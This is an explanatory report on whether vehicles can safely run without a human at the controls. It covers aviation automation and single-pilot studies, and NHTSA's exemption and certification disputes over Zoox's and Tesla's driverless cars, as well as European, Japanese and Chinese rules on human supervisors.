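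US Airways flight 1549 is the best-known rescue. In January 2009 the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all power from both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people aboard survived. He started the backup generator earlier than the checklist called for, which kept the flight computers running. In simulations for the investigation, some pilots reached a runway by turning back immediately, but the one who first waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a crew needs to understand the situation, did not. Software that calculated the glide at once might therefore have brought the aircraft back to an airport, but only if its designers had planned for the loss of both engines so low over a city.

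In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet over the French Alps. The aircraft crashed, killing all 150 people aboard. Leaving out the cockpit prevents this crime, but someone with access to the software or the control centre might then be able to harm many aircraft at once.

Counting cases like these cannot show whether pilots save more aircraft than they destroy. Investigators study crashes in detail, but a crew that deals with a fault may leave only an entry in a maintenance log. The claim that human error causes most accidents has the same weakness, since it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. There is also no fleet of pilotless airliners for comparison.

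### Malfunctions on ordinary flights

Some airlines let trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights and record what the crew has to deal with. A working group of US regulators and industry experts reported in 2013, based on such observations, that crews managed an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of flights. Many of these faults were minor, and automation could have handled some of them, so the figure does not measure how often pilots prevent crashes.

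What matters is how many malfunctions would end in a crash if nobody aboard dealt with them. Suppose, with an invented number, that it is one in 100,000. Removing the crew would then add a crash once in

5 × 100,000 = 500,000 flights

Airliners have recently had a fatal accident only about once in several million flights. If malfunctions often needed a person, removing the pilots would make flying much more dangerous, even if it also prevented every accident that pilots cause. But if only one malfunction in 10 million needed a person, and there was one malfunction every five flights, the added crashes would come once in 50 million flights, and removing the pilots could make flying safer. A manufacturer could better estimate how often a person is needed by replaying recorded malfunctions in a simulator with no crew, though this test would miss faults specific to the new aircraft.

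### A system that overrules fighter pilots

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can take control of a fighter from its pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it prompts the pilot to turn away. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control.

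Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a tight turn. His F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet before the system pulled it out of the dive. Otherwise, he would have hit the ground less than four seconds later.

The system's designers decided that it must first avoid endangering the aircraft or pilot, then avoid interfering with normal flying, including low-level missions, and only then prevent collisions. Putting non-interference ahead of collision prevention makes sense because pilots would have good reason to switch off a system that took control when they were flying low on purpose.

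The Air Force had stopped an earlier version of the programme in the 1990s. Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot who reviewed it in 2003, found that the earlier analysis "did not have denominators and was not usable". After adding flying hours to the accident reports, he concluded that most deaths in these aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

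The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. If so, it would prevent about 74% of all F-16 pilot deaths. However, the laboratory helped develop the system, and the claim describes what the system can do, not a measured fall in deaths.

The record in service is still encouraging. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS saved two pilots within four months of its introduction in September 2014. The Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* already credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and the company gives the same figures as minimums in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation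 Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Mapes's objection about denominators applies here too, because a count of saves leaves out needless interventions and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

Auto GCAS is evidence for giving automation final authority in a narrowly defined emergency, but much weaker evidence for removing the pilot, because it performs one manoeuvre lasting a few seconds and a person must then continue the flight. In development tests it performed 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure, which shows with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about once in 560 attempts. That is excellent for a backup such as Garmin Autoland, but far too uncertain for a function that every flight depends on. The fighter version would not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot either, because pilots can override it.

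### Whether a pilot may exceed the computer's limits

Airliners with electronic flight controls have software that restricts what pilots can do. Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether pilots should be able to override it.

On an Airbus in its normal mode, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, stalling the wing or loading the structure beyond 2.5 g, however hard the pilot moves the stick. On Boeing's 777 and 787, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

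The case for firm limits is that they let a frightened pilot use the aircraft's full performance without losing control. Sullenberger pulled his stick fully back in the last seconds before his aircraft hit the river, and the computers kept the wing from stalling. He has since argued that the software also prevented him from softening the impact. Boeing's approach lets the pilot exceed the limits in an emergency its engineers did not foresee, such as one in which damaging the aircraft is better than hitting a mountain.

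Firm limits also depend on correct data. In 2008 the computers of a Qantas A330 reacted to false readings by pitching the nose down twice, which injured more than 100 people. In the Air France accident, the computers responded to conflicting airspeed readings by switching to a backup mode called alternate law, which left the crew without stall protection when they needed it.

The dispute is hard to settle from accident rates, because the two makers' aircraft seldom crash and differ in many other ways. In an aircraft without a cockpit, every limit is firm because nobody can override it. The designer therefore needs sensors that do not all fail together, and software that can keep flying safely after rejecting their data.

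### One pilot awake, one asleep

Manufacturers have also proposed a smaller step, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and commissioned a study of it. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether it could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

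The researchers listed the situations a crew may face, from a fuel leak to a sick passenger, and worked out how each would change with one pilot in the cockpit. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and simulator experiments, one set in an A320 and one in an A350. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is equally safe. The table lists their five main concerns. Its last column extends the comparison to an aircraft with no pilot aboard, which the researchers did not assess.

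| Concern | With one pilot awake | With no pilot aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | Sensors detect it less reliably than a colleague, who took 90 seconds on average in an older simulation | A supervisor on the ground can still fall ill |
| Fatigue | 80% of crews in one experiment reported high fatigue | Moves to the ground, where a colleague can take over |
| Grogginess after waking | Can last up to 35 minutes | Disappears if supervisors don't sleep on duty |
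| Cross-checking | One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the other corrected it on returning | Something must still check the software's decisions |
| Toilet breaks | A shift lasts up to 150 minutes, but pilots go about every two hours | A colleague on the ground can cover |

Most of these problems arise because the design still depends on a human body in the cockpit. Going from two pilots to one may therefore be harder to justify, in some respects, than going from one to none. The study is evidence against a lone pilot in today's cockpits, but does not show that a well-designed pilotless aircraft would be less safe. However, removing both pilots would remove whatever they contribute when something breaks.

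If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically remain able to act for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this is feasible.

The target for handling sudden, complete incapacitation is also demanding. Rutten and colleagues put its probability for airline pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. If an aircraft with a lone pilot had to keep crashes from this cause to one in a billion hours, its automation and the second pilot together would have to handle 999 of every 1,000 cases.

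The sleep experiment had few participants. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as at other times, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers also withheld details of the systems they plan to install. A finding of "not demonstrated" therefore does not mean "shown to be unsafe". EASA limits its conclusion to current cockpits and will concentrate on proving new technology in flights that still have two pilots. It mentions a possible "Smart Cockpit" that would monitor the crew's alertness and guard against security threats, and that may one day support smaller crews.

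### Unions, manufacturers and airlines

Pilots' unions oppose the change. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them in Europe, argues that removing a safety professional from the cockpit will make flying less safe, and that the industry intends to move to single-pilot flights next. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes pilots as saying the study shows their concerns are "supported by science". The unions also have jobs to protect, but the study supports much of their safety argument.

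Manufacturers told the researchers that highly automated cockpits already allow one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) says that EASA paused its work after strong opposition from unions such as the Air Line Pilots Association, and that Airbus will probably continue its research. EASA itself attributes its change of direction to the results.

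Airlines have been more guarded. Cathay Pacific confirmed in 2021 that it was working with Airbus on the idea, but said it had not decided whether to use it. The savings depend on the rules for working hours. Long flights now carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting, and an airline would save the most if two could do the same work. The European Cockpit Association says the purpose of the scheme is to stretch the limits on flight time. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that regulators plan to relax those limits, and expected little economic benefit if they stay in place.

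### What the law requires

Under US rules, the pilot in command is "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft and may break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The rule does not require that person to be aboard. The Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation, allows pilotless aircraft to fly over another country only with that country's special permission.

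Wisk's supervisor could hold this authority from the ground, but if the link were lost, they would be legally responsible for an aircraft they could not command. A regulator that approves such a design should state in advance who is accountable for the software's decisions.

China has gone furthest. Its aviation regulator wrote special conditions for the EH216-S in 2022 because the existing rules did not fit a passenger aircraft without a pilot. EHang then needed several approvals:

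- a type certificate for the design, in October 2023;
- an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft;
- a production certificate, in April 2024, to build more of them;
- operators' certificates, in March 2025, for an EHang subsidiary and the company in Hefei.

A type certificate doesn't entitle anyone to sell rides, because the operator must separately show that it can run and maintain the service safely. It also doesn't oblige other countries to accept the aircraft.

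In the United States, the FAA is certifying the new electric air taxis as a special class. It sets criteria for each design from existing standards, adding new ones where those do not fit. Its 2024 rules for operating such aircraft assume a pilot on board, so Wisk needs new operating rules as well as approval of its design. Painter asked Congress in December 2025 for a regulatory framework for autonomous aircraft.

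A three-year federal programme lets selected companies test aircraft before the FAA has certified them, if they have begun the certification process. *Electric air taxis are finally ready for takeoff* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Wisk will take part in Texas. Being allowed to join does not show that the company's aircraft is safe enough for paying passengers.

The European Union requires two pilots for commercial flights in any turbojet aeroplane or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Wisk's four-seat aircraft would not fall under that rule, but drones that carry people are in EASA's "certified" category, which requires approval of the aircraft, the operator and the remote pilot. EASA first addressed air taxis with a pilot aboard, in rules that the EU adopted in 2024, and has left those without one for later.

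### Would people fly without a pilot?

In 2017 the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people, of whom 54% said they were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17% said they were likely to. About half would not buy a ticket even if it were cheaper. In an earlier study by Stephen Rice, Scott Winter and colleagues, people in both India and the United States preferred a pilot in the cockpit to an autopilot or a pilot on the ground, and the Americans felt more strongly about it.

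These answers came from people who had no such service to try, and most were probably imagining an airliner, not a ten-minute sightseeing flight. EHang's passengers in Hefei have flown without a pilot, but like Zoox's riders they are volunteers. Oreskovic describes the American public as wary of air taxis in general, including piloted ones, but gives no survey figures. As with robotaxis, people's choices would be better evidence than their answers. An operator could record those choices by selling the same short route with and without a pilot aboard.

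## Getting a car without controls approved in the United States

In the United States, each car manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and NHTSA may check the claim afterwards. The government does not examine a car's design beforehand, as an aviation authority does before an aircraft carries paying passengers. The standards cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and many of them assume that a person will drive. None of them tests how well a person or software drives.

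A robotaxi with ordinary controls therefore needs no approval from NHTSA, as Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026) explains. Waymo built its fleet this way. A company that wants to leave out the controls has three routes.

| Route | Who must prove what | Who decides | Limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the car under today's standards | The manufacturer needs good grounds for stating that the car meets every standard that applies to it | The manufacturer, before sale; NHTSA can challenge it later | None |
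| Obtain a temporary exemption | The manufacturer must show NHTSA that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies | NHTSA, before commercial use | 2,500 cars in any 12 months |
| Wait for the standards to change | NHTSA must show that a new rule is practicable, objective and serves safety | NHTSA; the manufacturer then certifies the car | None |

The first route is the quickest because the manufacturer does not have to show NHTSA its evidence before selling the car. But federal law forbids a company from certifying a car if it has reason to know the certificate is misleading in an important respect, Primary Ignition notes. A car without pedals is hard to certify under FMVSS 135, the brake standard, which requires service brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control".

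### The exemption and its cap

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists four grounds on which a manufacturer may apply for an exemption. One is financial hardship, open only to companies that built fewer than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year. Two others help companies develop a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle. Zoox used the fourth, that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that meets them.

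For this last ground, the company must describe how its car differs from a compliant one and supply test results that show where it falls short. It must also show that the car is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Because the comparison covers overall safety, a feature that no standard requires can make up for one that is missing. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

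For automated cars, NHTSA suggests that applicants add evidence about their software, testing and remote staff, including the ratio of remote staff to cars, which Waymo declined to give San Francisco. Applicants can leave this evidence out, but NHTSA may then ask for it.

The annual cap of 2,500 cars applies to each manufacturer. NHTSA counts every exempt car that a company sells or builds for commercial use on public roads, so a company cannot avoid the limit by keeping the cars and selling only rides. An exemption on this ground lasts up to two years. Cars built during that time can stay in use afterwards but remain subject to its terms. Because the cap limits production rather than the number of cars in service, a manufacturer can put up to 5,000 cars on the road before it needs a renewal. If it applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires, the exemption continues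 until NHTSA decides.

Five thousand cars is more than Waymo's fleet in September 2026. Zoox had 105 cars on public roads in July, so the cap will not limit it for some time. The cap would prevent Tesla from building Cybercabs by the million as it plans, because the first million would take 400 years at 2,500 a year.

The cap also limits how many people are exposed to a bad design, though even a rare fault can appear within weeks in a fleet of 5,000.

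### Zoox's four years

In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified its car as meeting all the standards, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Zoox later defended the certification as a good-faith reading of the rules, which NHTSA read differently. The company's position had some basis, because NHTSA had accepted that a manufacturer acting with reasonable care may certify a car even if nobody can carry out the exact test procedure on it. In December 2024 the agency gave Zoox an inspection report listing apparent violations, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025).

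Zoox instead obtained a different kind of exemption, for research and demonstrations. NHTSA had long reserved this exemption for imports, and granted it to 347 foreign-built automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024. In April 2025 it extended the programme to vehicles built in the United States, and on 4 August NHTSA (2025) approved Zoox's request. The agency closed its investigation, and Zoox had to cover or remove any statement that its cars met the standards. No court ruled on Zoox's original argument, so another company could still make it.

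The demonstration exemption had 28 conditions. Zoox could not charge fares, and it could run no more than 50 cars at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving and met with the agency. It had to report crashes within one business day, and report any car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes within five business days. When the exemption ended, Zoox had to prove that it had exported the cars, destroyed them or taken them off public roads.

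Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025. The Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* opened the application to public comment in March 2026 and drew 120 responses. The exemption took effect on 31 July, four days before the demonstration permit expired, and runs until 31 July 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). In the same package, NHTSA changed its rules so that an exemption can cover cars built before it was issued. Zoox could therefore start charging fares in the cars it already had.

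The one precedent for a vehicle without a driver was Nuro's R2X delivery vehicle, which NHTSA (2020) exempted from standards meant to protect occupants because it carried none. Zoox had a harder case to make because its car carries passengers, who need that protection even when none of them is driving.

### What Zoox must do in return

Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, gives the main conditions of the commercial exemption:

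- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- Zoox may not run its cars in bad weather or carry children under eight on their own.
- It must tell NHTSA about major hardware and software releases.
- It must report each month on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and occasions when the ADS disengaged, and must send data, video and police reports after a crash.
- NHTSA may change, suspend or withdraw its permission, and may order the whole fleet to stop operating if it identifies an imminent danger.

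Carrier Management (2026) also reports that Zoox may not sell the cars to the public and that the remote staff must work in the United States. Zoox's centres are already there, so the staffing rule changes nothing today, but it prevents Zoox from later moving the work abroad, as Waymo has done with about half of its agents.

The remote-assistance condition may be looser than in 2025, when it required an attentive assistant. If the law firm's wording is exact, assistants now only have to be available, which is closer to how Zoox describes its TeleGuidance staff.

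NHTSA's power to halt the fleet is the strongest condition. It would usually do better to let the cars finish their trips or reach the kerb first, to avoid stranding passengers in traffic, as happened in Wuhan.

NHTSA put the operating conditions in a separate document, an "operational authorization", which it can revise by letter, so it can add or remove a city without reopening the exemption. This is sensible for software that changes every few weeks. But the public commented on the application before these conditions existed, and a series of small extensions could add up to a service very different from the original.

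### Why NHTSA did not ask for better driving

In its decision, NHTSA wrote that it had "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption. In the same passage, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, the agency noted that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver.

The reasoning follows from the law, which requires NHTSA to compare the Zoox car with a car that meets the standards. The agency can check whether the Zoox stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. It has no similar benchmark for driving skill, because the standards don't specify how well a compliant car must be driven. Waymo can put any software into a car with pedals without breaking a federal standard, so a driving test for Zoox alone would penalize the company for leaving out a pedal.

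This argument is weakest on the public-interest test. NHTSA attached conditions to the exemption that restrict where and when Zoox's software may drive, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management that the agency could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems. Since NHTSA can act on bad driving after granting an exemption, it might reasonably have asked for more proof that the software drives well before granting one. NHTSA could reply that without an agreed measure of good driving, any pass mark it chose would be arbitrary.

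The finding that Zoox's car is as safe as a compliant one covers only the vehicle, and leaves open whether the software drives as well as a person. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project with an SAE affiliate to gather data for the first performance standards, so a federal driving test is unlikely before 2029. Until then, the agency relies mainly on recalls, which happen only after something has gone wrong, as when Zoox's car drove into smoke.

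### Tesla certifies the Cybercab itself

Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, an approach that had failed for Zoox, and told NHTSA that the car met every applicable standard. It began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars, to examine the technical data behind the certification and how much Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply.

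A week later NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Press accounts suggest that the agency is considering three possible defences.

Tesla may argue that a rule about a foot control does not apply to a car that no one will drive. That argument makes practical sense, but NHTSA has said publicly that a manufacturer could not certify a car without a foot brake, according to Primary Ignition. The order also cites the agency's 2022 statement that further changes to the standards would "likely be necessary" before anyone could sell a car driven only by an ADS, unless it had an exemption.

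Tesla may instead have certified the car with a steering wheel and pedals temporarily attached, which would be little evidence that the version passengers ride in meets the safety standards. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* reports that the order asks whether removing the controls would break the law against disabling required safety equipment.

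NHTSA also asked whether people aboard can move the car from the touchscreen. The on-screen joystick could help Tesla show that a person can control the car, but it seems unlikely to count as a foot control.

Tesla had until 30 September to reply and asked for eight more weeks. NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla met that deadline, but Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that its public response was a single sentence claiming that the entire file was confidential. The only substantial document in the public file is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether to accept the confidentiality claim and can make Tesla release a public version. By early November the agency had neither found the Cybercab in breach of any standard nor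 cleared it.

An important difference between the two routes is how much the public learns. Zoox withheld parts of its application, but it had to publish the rest and let critics respond. Tesla has carried passengers since September without publicly explaining how a car with no brake pedal meets a standard that requires one.

The penalties for not answering are small for a company of Tesla's size. They are $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, so a single violation would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum. Primary Ignition adds that an officer who signed a false answer could face prison.

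A finding that the certificate was wrong would be more serious, because manufacturers must recall cars that don't comply. Even then, Tesla might be able to keep its existing cars on the road by applying for an exemption under the new rule on vehicles already built. About 1,000 cars would be within the cap, but mass production would exceed it. The remedy would be harder to arrange once private owners had cars, and Tesla hopes to start delivering to them in December.

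Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* describes Tesla as betting that its reading of the rules will hold up, or that the rules will change before the dispute matters. The second outcome looks more likely, because Zoox's dispute lasted about two years and this time NHTSA is already rewriting the standards. A Tesla executive has called the agency "a partner", but NHTSA replied in September that the existing standards remain in force until the rewriting is finished.

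### A brake standard without a pedal

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed amending FMVSS 135 to drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in cars designed never to be driven by a person. This would also remove the hazard of a pedal within a passenger's reach. Cars that keep manual controls would still have to meet the existing standard in full, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. It is unclear which group a Cybercab with an on-screen joystick would fall into.

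The stopping distances stay the same. From a speed of *V* km/h, the basic test allows a car

0.1 × *V* + 0.006 × *V*²

metres to stop, which comes to 10 + 60 = 70 m from 100 km/h. The first term allows about a third of a second for the brakes to respond, and the second requires steady braking of about 6.4 m/s².

The braking test currently measures stopping distance from the moment the test driver presses the pedal, so a car without a pedal needs a different starting point. If the measurement began only when the brakes started to slow the car, a car that took 0.36 seconds to respond would travel 10 m that the test didn't count. To keep the distance limits as strict as they are now, the measurement has to include the delay between the command to brake and the braking itself.

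The proposal would also prohibit a car from relying solely on braking commands sent from outside it, such as a remote operator's signal. Such a car would lose its brakes whenever the connection dropped.

The proposed brake test checks whether a car can stop when its software commands braking, so a car could pass and still fail to brake for a pedestrian. In the Cruise crash, the brakes worked, but the software made the car move again.

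The pedal is one of many obstacles. The next table compares the standards from which Zoox is partly exempt with those reportedly singled out in the order to Tesla, and shows which ones NHTSA is changing.

| FMVSS | Subject | Zoox partly exempt | Singled out in Tesla's order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and displays | No | Yes | Planned |
| 102 | Gear selection and display | No | Yes | Proposed |
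| 103, 104 | Windscreen defrosting and wiping | Yes | No | Proposed |
| 108 | Lamps and turn signals | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| 110 | Tyre information placards | No | No | Proposed |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear view | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| 126 | Electronic stability control | No | Yes | Planned |
| 135 | Brakes | Yes | Yes | Proposed |
| 201, 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash | Yes | No | Planned, for sun visors and warning labels |
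| 205 | Window glass | Yes | No | None announced |

None of these changes was in force in September 2026, and Primary Ignition doubts that the brake rule will take effect before 2028. NHTSA says that once the work is complete, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary". A car like Zoox's may still need one, since NHTSA's lists don't include the window-glass standard.

### The case for changing the rules, and against

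Tesla and Waymo both support the changes, Infobae reports, although Waymo's current cars don't need them. MEMA (2026), which represents parts suppliers, argues that a standard needs updating when it demands particular hardware instead of a result. A rule that a car must stop within 70 m protects people whether or not there is a driver, unlike a rule that somebody must use a foot to stop it. R Street Institute, a free-market policy group, backed Zoox's exemption on similar grounds but accepted that the applicant has the burden of proof.

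On the other side, Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway Safety told Axios that there was "no evidence yet" that automated vehicles are safe. Her claim is too sweeping for Waymo, which has published years of crash data, but it is a fair challenge to companies with shorter records. The Transportation Trades Department opposed the exemption in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026) on behalf of transport unions, many of whose members drive for a living.

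Critics object to changing the pedal rule because it is, largely by accident, the only point at which NHTSA can stop a driverless car before it carries passengers. Few of them claim that an unused pedal makes anyone safer. Zoox had to accept remote assistants, monthly reports and a fleet-wide halt because it needed an exemption. If only the standards change, a later company could certify the same kind of car without accepting any of these conditions.

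Independent engineers have proposed that regulators fill that gap by requiring developers to follow the industry's own safety standards. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of automated vehicles, has argued for this for years. The standards cover how a company finds hazards and shows that it has controlled them, so NHTSA would not have to invent a driving test first. The agency's guidance to exemption applicants already mentions UL 4600, but only as something they may wish to consider. The best course would be to drop the pedal requirement and make such standards mandatory at the same time.

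### AV STEP, Congress and the states

On 15 January 2025 NHTSA formally proposed closer oversight through a voluntary programme called AV STEP, but it has since withdrawn the proposal. Companies would have submitted to independent safety assessments and reported data in return for recognition and an easier path to exemptions. Cars that comply with the standards, such as Waymo's, would also have been eligible, but a company with nothing to gain from joining could have stayed out. Parts of the proposal remain in Zoox's operational authorization.

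Congress could give NHTSA the authority it says it lacks. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the exemption cap in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed it. A House committee's draft of the BUILD 250 Act, released in May 2026, would require makers of automated commercial vehicles to document that each vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. NHTSA told Zoox it could not demand such proof. The draft's requirement does not cover ordinary passenger cars, and Baker Donelson describes the wider efforts in Congress as apparently stalled.

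States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and decide who may carry passengers for money. Federal law stops them from setting their own standard for anything an FMVSS covers, so California could not require a brake pedal once NHTSA had dropped that requirement. But no FMVSS covers driving, which is why California could bar Waymo's taxis from its freeways and set rules on how companies respond to emergency crews.

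A federal exemption doesn't override these state powers. When NHTSA approved Zoox's paid service, the company still had to meet Nevada's and California's requirements, Smart Cities Dive reported. Its rides in San Francisco were still free in late November. NHTSA wants its future performance standards to replace what it calls a patchwork of state rules. If those standards are weak, states could lose the power to require more.

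## How other countries decide whether a human fallback is required

The main US federal obstacle to a car like Zoox's was its lack of a brake pedal, but in most of Europe it was a treaty that required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Governments have since relaxed that requirement in different ways. Depending on the trip, they still require somebody in the car who can take over, require a supervisor elsewhere, or hold a company responsible for everything the car does.

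### The treaty that required a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common traffic rules so that people can drive between member countries. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Since 2016 an amendment has allowed systems that help with the driving if they meet UN technical rules, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. This amendment covered driver assistance, but a car with nobody at the wheel still did not meet the requirement to have a driver.

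In 2020 eight countries, including France, Russia and Sweden, proposed a new Article 34 bis to provide "greater levels of legal certainty" (United Nations, 2020). The article deems a car to have a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with the country's own law on operating such cars (UK government, 2021).

The article took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* in the Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty register. It allows countries to admit driverless cars but does not require them to, and it applies only within the country whose rules the car meets. It therefore does not give a robotaxi that is legal in Munich the right to drive into Austria. The convention does not bind China, Japan or the United States, which are not parties to it.

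### Requiring a driver who can take over

In Germany, whoever switches on a Level 3 system remains the driver even while the car steers itself, under the Road Traffic Act as published by Haufe. The driver may look away from the road but must take over at once when the system requests it or when it is obvious that the system can no longer work as intended. For people using driver assistance, turning away from the road can still count as negligence, according to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament.

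The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the corresponding person a "user-in-charge", meaning someone in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while an authorised feature drives. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for the way the car drives. For most other purposes they count as the driver, so they still need a licence and must stay sober.

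Some of this protection continues after a handover. Suppose the car enters a bend too fast and returns control a second before it leaves the road. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person is not guilty of an offence caused by the car's earlier driving, unless they then drove worse than one could reasonably expect of a "careful and competent driver in the circumstances". In Merat and colleagues' simulator study, drivers needed up to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, and a court might allow for that when it considers "the circumstances".

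The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* largely follows a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, according to its explanatory notes. In their joint 2022 report, the commissions argued that someone who is not watching the road cannot realistically be expected to deal with a burst tyre or a sign closing the road. They therefore wanted the user-in-charge to be required to respond only to a clear request. Holding that person liable for anything else would punish them for driving they did not do and had no fair chance to correct.

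SAE, by contrast, expects a Level 3 user to respond to a burst tyre. The commissions' position fits the evidence on unannounced failures better. Germany's rule about obvious circumstances falls between these positions. It could leave drivers responsible for something they missed while legally looking away.

Few drivers are in this position so far. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both announced in early 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems in Germany, citing high costs and low demand, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

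### Requiring a supervisor elsewhere

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving removed the driver but kept a human. A company may run Level 4 vehicles in an operating area that the authorities have approved. However, a natural person called the technical supervisor must be able to intervene in an emergency, as the law firm Luther explains in Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*. Under the Road Traffic Act, the supervisor must:

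- assess a manoeuvre that the car proposes, and approve it if it is safe;
- switch off the automated driving when the car signals that this is necessary, after which the car brings itself to a stop;
- assess the car's reports on its own condition and act on them;
- contact the passengers without delay once the car has reached a minimal risk condition.

The technical supervisor does not drive the car. The car must operate without anyone watching it continuously, reject any instruction that would endanger somebody, and stop by itself if the radio link fails. The supervisor is therefore a legally required remote assistant, not a human fallback.

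The supervisor has one power that the car lacks, which is to allow exceptions to traffic rules. If the car could continue only by breaking a rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop and propose a way forward, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it.

As adopted in 2022, the ordinance that implements the law required supervisors to have a driving licence and a qualification as an engineer or certified technician. Remote driving is a different job from supervising, and a separate German ordinance has allowed it since 2025.

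The German law is written mainly for companies. Kleemann and Arzt (2021, *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*) point out that it puts most duties on the vehicle's keeper, and that a private person who wants a car for personal use could hardly meet them. A household in Germany that bought a Cybercab would face this problem even if the car were approved.

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has also let an operator run Level 4 vehicles without a driver if the prefecture's public safety commission approves its plan. The operator must put a trained supervisor either in the vehicle or at remote monitoring equipment. If the equipment stops working properly, the supervisor must end the automated trip. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene.

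China has gone further by specifying how many supervisors a taxi fleet needs. A trial guide that the Ministry of Transport issued in December 2023 allows a fully automated taxi to use a remote safety officer instead of one aboard if the city government agrees, but requires at least one officer for every three cars. At that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 remote agents on duty in early 2026, when it had about 70.

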